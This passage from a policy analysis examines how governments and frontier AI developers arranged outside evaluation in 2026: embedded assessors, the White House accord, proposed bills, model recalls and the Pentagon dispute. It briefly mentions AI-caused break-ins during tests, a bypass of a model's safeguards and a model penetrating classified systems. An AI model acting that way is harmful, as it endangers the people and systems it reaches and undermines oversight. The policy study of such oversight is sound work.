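An auditor's findings may lead to repairs even if they stay secret, because the board committee is supposed to act on them. Secrecy matters most when the board doesn't act. In the earlier illustration, a 0.5 chance of discovery could hold a firm to an effort of 5, but only if the public learned of every breach the auditor found. If only one in five of those breaches became public, the expected loss from cheating would fall from $25 million to $5 million, and the firm would have reason to keep its promise only up to an effort of about 2.2.

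Publishing an evaluator's full report would be a mistake, since a detailed account of a weakness in a developer's security could help a thief. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the developer a narrow right to remove sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the removals affected the conclusions. This would protect secrets without letting the developer delete a finding just because it was embarrassing.

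### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Nuclear plants, large banks and American slaughterhouses already have resident inspectors. METR tried the idea at Anthropic in March. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, though OpenAI had planned for two. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

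Both companies have since made longer arrangements. Anthropic announced its own on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The table compares these arrangements with Charnock and colleagues' recommendations.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Several organisations, if the work needs different skills |
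| Scope | Access similar to an employee's | A scope agreed with each assessor | Access equal to that of internal risk staff or senior alignment researchers |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently | A detailed public report at least every three months |
| Company's rights | Narrow redactions | Redaction of confidential information, and requests for delay | Narrow redactions, which the assessor discloses if they matter |

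Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks stronger than OpenAI's with any single assessor. Six people with broad access can follow an unexpected lead, while an assessor with a fixed scope may have to ask permission first. However, OpenAI has brought in a wider range of skills, including those of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, and Goodfire, which studies their internal workings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

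The right to redact "confidential information" could be modest or sweeping, because a company can treat almost anything about its internal systems as confidential. A request to delay publication could also matter a great deal. If an assessor finds a weakness two weeks before a launch, a month's delay means customers learn of it after they have started using the model. An assessor can presumably refuse the request, but one that hopes to keep its access to the company may prefer not to.

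Payment is therefore only part of the independence problem. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Even an assessor that takes no fee needs the developer's laptops and permissions, and the developer can decline to continue the arrangement. Charnock and colleagues add that people who work alongside a company's staff for years may become less critical. They suggest that colleagues who work elsewhere periodically review the findings.

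Anthropic likened METR's staff to resident bank examiners. Their access may be similar in practice, but a federal bank examiner works for an agency with legal authority over the bank, and the bank cannot replace that agency with one it likes better. METR has no legal authority over Anthropic. If METR found a serious danger and the company ignored it, METR's main options would be to alert the board and to publish. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors eventually be able to take the most serious unresolved problems to a government body.

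### The other four signers

Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have publicly committed to less. Their firmest promises have deadlines in December and January. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier answered a detailed METR questionnaire about their models, their internal use of AI and how they monitor it. The answers gave METR non-public information, but their accuracy depends on each company's honesty and knowledge of its own systems.

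Google DeepMind's safety framework already provides for external evaluations "as appropriate", so the accord removes some of the company's discretion. Elon Musk has expressed general support for embedded assessments. xAI had the least extensive public record of the three in earlier comparisons of safety frameworks, so an auditor could make more of a difference there.

Nvidia could contribute more as a chip supplier than as an audited company, because the highest level of assurance relies on hardware that can prove which computations a developer has run. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy tools, has tried a related technique with Anthropic and the UK's AISI, using secure areas on Nvidia chips to keep the company's and the evaluator's information private from each other. So far, this has worked only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

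### What the accord caused

Anthropic and OpenAI would probably have brought in embedded assessors without the accord. Before the signing, Amodei publicly said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to giving outside evaluators continuing access, desks in its offices and company laptops. OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar promise. METR had tested the idea six months before the accord, and the summer's attacks had given both companies a strong reason to go further. Rugaber and colleagues noted at the time that the companies had already taken or promised some of the accord's steps.

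The European code was another possible influence, because Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had all accepted its safety chapter, which includes provisions on independent evaluators. State law may have a similar effect. Charnock and colleagues cite Illinois's SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. A company that already needs an auditor under Illinois law or the European code gives up little by promising the White House that it will use one.

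The accord is more likely to have affected Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which had made fewer specific promises about outside audits. Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, offer a rough comparison, although Microsoft's Satya Nadella has expressed general support for embedded assessments. If the two companies hire similar auditors by early 2027, the accord probably made little difference. If only the signers do, it may have mattered, but a comparison with two companies is too small to prove it.

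### Bills that would make evaluation compulsory

Before the accord existed, some of its signers had wanted a law. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes a week in June when OpenAI published a plan for federal rules and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. OpenAI wrote in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that the federal government has capabilities no private company can replicate, such as access to classified intelligence. But Congress was stuck, and in September Johnson told reporters that agreement had been "elusive" and that advances in AI had made earlier proposals obsolete.

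By 4 December, members of Congress had made three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main distinguishing features |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
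| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to real bank examination, because the inspectors inside the companies would work for the government. It would also combine inspection with the liability that Pascal and other critics want. Its main practical weakness is delay. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its measures would not start until about July 2028, and by then models may be far more capable than those the Act was written for.

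Anthropic had been circulating a weaker bill. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The court requirement would have protected developers from arbitrary orders like the one that took Claude Fable 5 offline, but by the time officials could prove that a danger was imminent, it might be too late to prevent it. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

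Amodei's November proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* went further in some respects. He called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. That last power matters because a model can cause damage before its release, as the summer's incidents showed. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping rules for its own benefit. Large developers can afford compliance more easily than small ones, but Anthropic would also be subject to the power Amodei proposed, and it had already had two models recalled under a less predictable one.

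Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need President Trump's signature. According to Duball, Trump opposes federal AI legislation. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

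The companies agreed to deadlines a month after the election. The timing fits Segerson and Miceli's model, in which firms promise more as a law becomes more likely. Another possible explanation is that the task force needed two months to organise a meeting.

The new majority can also pressure companies without passing a law. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. A congressional committee doesn't need the president's approval to demand documents, so it could ask the six companies for their auditors' reports and question executives about any problems they had left unfixed.

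## The cases compared

The table applies the six tests to the seven cases. "Neither" means companies and governments had little to withhold from each other. The last column gives a plain answer because networks and hierarchies can both keep their terms secret.

| Case | Who starts it | Who sets the terms | Cost of refusal | Power to penalise | Mutual need | Can outsiders see the terms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
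| White House promises, 2023 | Mixed | Mixed | Network | Network | Neither | Yes |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Network | Network | Network | Network | Neither | Yes |
| British testing | Network | Network | Network | Network | Network | Partly |
| American testing | Mixed | Mixed | Network, then hierarchy from June 2026 | Hierarchy | Network | Partly |
| Pentagon purchasing | Hierarchy | Mixed | Hierarchy | Hierarchy | Network | Mostly through a lawsuit |
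| European code | Hierarchy | Hierarchy | Network | Hierarchy | Mixed | Yes |
| White House accord, 2026 | Network | Network | Network | Network | Neither | Yes |

Only British testing counts as a network on all of the first five tests, and no case counts as a hierarchy on all five. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic severely while its own staff depended on Anthropic's models. The European Commission can fine Meta for breaking the AI Act but could do nothing when Meta refused to sign the code.

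### Entries open to dispute

**White House promises.** Officials with legal authority over the companies started the arrangement and drafted its terms, which suggests a hierarchy. But the companies advised on the text and could decline it, so both entries in this row are mixed. The row excludes Executive Order 14110, which companies had to obey.

**British testing.** In September 2026 the White House pressured OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI. The table row covers only the developers' relationship with Britain, which had no way to punish them.

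**American testing.** The White House would dispute that there was a change in June, since it says that developers need no permission to release a model. The recall of Fable 5 and the limited launch of GPT-5.6 are better evidence of what might happen to a developer that refuses. The government's legal power to penalise developers is less certain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the Commerce Department probably relied on a type of letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. But export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to some remote access. A court might therefore have ruled against the department, but Anthropic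 switched its models off within hours.

**Pentagon purchasing.** The two sides exchanged draft contracts for three months, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already fixed the most important term. Anthropic's victory in California does not change the entry on penalties. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government had to win only one of the two cases to create risks for contractors. Mutual need is weakening as the Pentagon moves its systems to other suppliers.

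**European code.** When Meta refused to sign the code, it lost only an easier way to show compliance. A critic could still treat the code as part of the AI Act and mark the consequences of refusal as hierarchical. Mutual need is mixed because the Commission can demand documents without a company's consent but relies on companies to notice what their own agents have done.

**White House accord.** The administration that recalled Fable 5 could use export controls against a signer. But Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the accord without any visible penalty, so "network" seems the right label for now. The label would look wrong if a company lost a contract for missing the December deadline to hire an auditor.

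### Partnership between bodies that need each other

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue that governments and developers have to cooperate because no single government or body has the capacity to govern advanced AI without industry and outside experts. They prefer many overlapping centres to one authority, so that if one centre fails, the others can carry on. Their model is the internet, whose technical standards come from a loose group of organisations with limited government involvement. They write mainly about cooperation between countries, but the argument also applies to testing, where developers and governments each know things that the other does not.

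British testing fits this account best, since AISI kept its access even as a British law became less likely. CAISI's discovery of flaws in ChatGPT Agent also fits.

AISI was as skilled in September 2026 as it had been in August, but it temporarily lost access to some models because the White House asked for a delay. The overlap that Kerry and colleagues value gave the public some protection, since American officials were reviewing new models, but it gave Britain less protection. Rost notes that the United States had already withdrawn from joint testing commitments within the international network of safety institutes.

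A developer that kept giving generous access to a testing body with nothing left to offer would be stronger evidence against the partnership account. This could happen with CAISI. If its best scientists left and companies still gave it models just as early, fear of the government would explain their behaviour better than mutual need.

### Command under a voluntary label

Critics of the American review think it is mandatory in practice. The Cato Institute calls it "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than formal licensing because a company can hardly dispute an informal decision. Days after the recall, policy researcher Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that frontier developers now need "an explicit green light from the government". He compared the recall with decisions by the Food and Drug Administration, which must explain in writing why it rejects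 a drug and whose decisions a company can appeal.

The way the recall happened supports them. According to Trump adviser David Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein summarises, the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. If so, the request became an order once the company said no. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick after realising that the letter would force the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying of Anthropic in September, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side."

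This account explains the Pentagon dispute and American testing since June 2026, but little else in the table. Eight companies signed at Seoul and never published a proper framework, and no government punished them. Even the recall may have had more to do with one company than with a general licensing system. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later makes the single-company explanation less convincing.

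A developer that openly declined a review, released a highly capable model anyway and faced no consequences would be evidence against the command account. No such case is public, and one might be hard to find because neither the government nor the developer has to disclose whether a review took place.

### Self-regulation with public approval

A different criticism is that governments demand too little and make companies look more responsible than they are. Rost describes voluntary commitments as self-referential, because developers define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. He rates them as failing four of six criteria, including accountability. He made these ratings alone, and warns that his six cases can't show whether the failures come from weak institutions or from the difficulty of overseeing such capable models.

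Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on how to govern AI models while they are in use, argues that voluntary schemes formalise what willing companies already do, and so produce "a floor that binds only the signatories".

The 2026 accord is open to this criticism. Sanger (2026) reports in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that President Trump said the signers would be "policing each other". Sanger contrasts them with Boeing, which cannot certify its own aircraft as ready to fly. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 promises, told Sanger that the Biden administration had known voluntary pledges would not be enough. Buchanan has since consulted for Anthropic and other companies.

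This account fits the three signing events, at which nobody gained the power to punish broken promises. It only partly fits the Seoul summit, whose deadline probably led several companies to write frameworks sooner than they otherwise would have. It fits the Pentagon dispute badly, because officials attacked a company's own rules instead of endorsing them.

The accord's first audits will provide a better test. If an auditor found a serious fault at Meta, and Meta postponed a launch to fix it although no law required the delay, critics would have to accept that the accord had changed Meta's behavior. The case would be stronger if a company outside the accord found a similar fault and released its model on time. But outsiders will learn of such a case only if the company or its auditor chooses to publish it.

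### Private governance under public supervision

As Ball explains, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield treats how much catastrophic risk to tolerate as a democratic question and how to stay within that limit as a technical one. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman argue that private bodies can do things government cannot, but cannot replace it in the functions that it alone can perform.

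In several of these cases, the wrong people answered the question. After Seoul, each company set its own limit for intolerable risk, although the public would bear much of the harm. In June 2026, senior officials decided how serious a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards was, and more than 100 security specialists then asked them to reconsider. In their letter, the specialists called Anthropic's models good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

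*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee several competing private certifiers. A developer that met a heightened standard of care could choose to be certified by one of them, which would protect it from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. As in a network, a developer that declined would forgo only the benefit of taking part, but the certifiers would answer to a public authority.

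The White House accord provides for private auditors without official supervision or a legal reward. Ball's reward would give developers a stronger incentive to comply if breaking the rules meant losing the reward, much as a government contract did in the earlier example. The drawback is that some victims of misuse could no longer sue the developer. Victims of accidents like the break-ins of summer 2026 could still sue, because those happened in tests, not through customers' misuse.

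Competition between certifiers could lead to better tests or to more lenient ones. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but they would depend on officials recognising poor certifiers. That takes much of the same expertise as testing a model, so a government would still need something like AISI.

### What each lever changed

Export controls and the European AI Act appear below alongside convening and the three main levers, because they had some of the clearest effects.

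| Lever | What companies promised | What they did | What they withdrew | Evidence of the lever's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convening | Tests, safety frameworks and outside auditors | 12 of 20 Seoul signatories published a framework | Anthropic's unconditional promise to pause | Fair for frameworks, weak for conduct |
| Funding | Model access for AISI | Let AISI test more than 30 models by April 2026 | Some access, temporarily, in September 2026 | Fair for access, weak for safeguards |
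| Audit | Early access for CAISI | OpenAI fixed two flaws within one business day | Nothing known | Good for individual repairs |
| Procurement | Fewer limits on military use | OpenAI accepted a Pentagon deal | Anthropic offered to drop all but two of its restrictions | Good for Anthropic's offer, weak for other companies |
| Export controls | More access, staff and computing power for government testing | Anthropic added a new classifier | Two models went offline for nearly three weeks | Good for the release, weak for safety |
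| AI Act | Ten safety and security commitments | OpenAI and Anthropic answered formal questions | Nothing known | Good for disclosure to officials |

The most convincing evidence links a specific finding to a specific change. CAISI identified two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them. The Pentagon case is also well documented because the court saw the emails in which Anthropic made concessions. European officials judged what the companies had volunteered to be insufficient, then used their legal powers to ask for more.

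The evidence on Fable 5 is stronger than Anthropic's account alone suggests. An American official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, which led to further fixes. Anthropic, however, said CAISI had agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. Both sources had an interest in how the episode looked. If the official was right, government testing led directly to changes in a frontier model's safeguards. But this happened while the company's main products were offline, so the episode can't show that Anthropic would have made the same changes after an ordinary voluntary test.

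Timing is the only evidence for several other apparent effects. Google DeepMind revised its framework a week before the Paris summit and added a threshold for manipulation two months after the European code covered that risk. The accord's signers agreed to deadlines a month after Democrats won Congress. The timing of each change is consistent with government influence, but each change also has another plausible explanation.

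The effect of funding is hard to judge because the cases don't include a country similar to Britain but without a well-funded testing body. AISI's access to models suggests that expertise attracts cooperation, but Britain also hosted the first summit and has close ties with the companies. If another country built a comparable institute and failed to get access to models, funding would seem less important.

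Governments' responsibility for some withdrawals is clearer than their responsibility for most improvements. The Pentagon wanted fewer usage restrictions and got an offer to remove many of them. The White House wanted British testers to wait, and at least one model did not reach them on time. By contrast, no government seems to have asked Anthropic to end its unconditional promise to pause.

### One government, two policies

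In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, while CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, kept its testing agreement with the company. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls this "institutional inconsistency".

The two policies conflict less than they seem to. CAISI also tests Chinese models, so testing a product does not imply that the government trusts its maker. The Pentagon could reasonably refuse to build weapons systems around a model with usage restrictions while scientists in another department studied the model's capabilities.

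The Pentagon's behaviour is harder to defend. In April, Axios reported that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and one source said its use had spread more widely in the department. In May, government lawyers defended the blacklisting in court while officials tried to work out how to use Mythos against cyber threats, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

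Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described Mythos as a "national security moment" but said the department would not use Anthropic as a vendor, according to MeriTalk. The Pentagon had also argued that Anthropic might tamper with what it supplied. A department with that concern should be especially reluctant to accept an Anthropic program that searches government networks for weaknesses, although a short-term exception for an unusually useful tool makes some sense.

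The contradiction continued in September. Lutnick said the administration trusted Anthropic, but a day later, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*, Michael said the company was still a supply chain risk. The White House has also changed direction on oversight in general. It set up government scrutiny of new models in June and then endorsed corporate "self-policing" in September, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

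Conflicting policies make cooperation less attractive because one agency may punish a developer that has satisfied another. In the earlier example, a 13-day limited preview was worthwhile if refusal carried at least a 0.68 chance of a 19-day recall, assuming that cooperation removed the risk of a recall. If a company that cooperated still faced a 0.2 chance of a recall, its expected delay would be 13 + 0.2 × 19 = 16.8 days, and cooperation would be worthwhile only if the chance of a recall after refusal was at least about 0.88 (16.8 ÷ 19). Anthropic had reason to doubt that cooperation would prevent a recall, since government experts had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before other officials took the model offline.

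Divisions within a government can also help a company that has allies there. Axios reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked with the White House chief of staff to re-engage Anthropic. A smaller developer might not have such a senior ally.

### What the state needs from developers

The American government had security reasons to keep working with Anthropic. In June, Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, told a hearing that Mythos had got into nearly all the government's classified systems within hours. The NSA declined to comment, but an official separately confirmed to the Associated Press that the model had found vulnerabilities in such systems. The government needs to find and repair these flaws before an adversary gets a similar model. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) concluded that the government "couldn't ice Anthropic out for long".

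Officials also needed Anthropic's staff to explain its products. During the recall, the company sent engineers to Washington, and its co-founder Tom Brown went through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists. Officials therefore relied on the company they were judging as one of their main sources of information. Britain has less of this problem because AISI is much larger than CAISI.

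The Pentagon may not depend on one company for long. Michael expected OpenAI, Google and xAI to develop capabilities like Mythos's soon, according to Business Today's *Pentagon deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI cyber model*. But the Pentagon would still depend on these few companies, because the government does not build its own frontier models.

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a paper on the global governance of AI, regards the shift of power from public to private hands as the main limit on existing institutions. The recall of Fable 5 shows that officials can take some of that power back in an evening. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a less dramatic way, in which the government chooses the vendors it will depend on and sets the terms for taking part. A government can thus command a company while depending on it, as the Pentagon entry in the table suggests.

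This dependence does not reliably make models safer. It helped Anthropic defend its two bans, but another company could use it to resist an audit. An agency that relied on that company's model to patch classified networks would also be reluctant to punish the company for breaking a promise.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that governments keep a register of every defence and intelligence programme that deploys frontier AI. Governments could classify a programme's details but not the existence of its record. They would buy only from suppliers that had answered standard questions about control and accountability. The register could help legislators see how many programmes would be disrupted if a supplier withdrew its model or another part of the government banned it.
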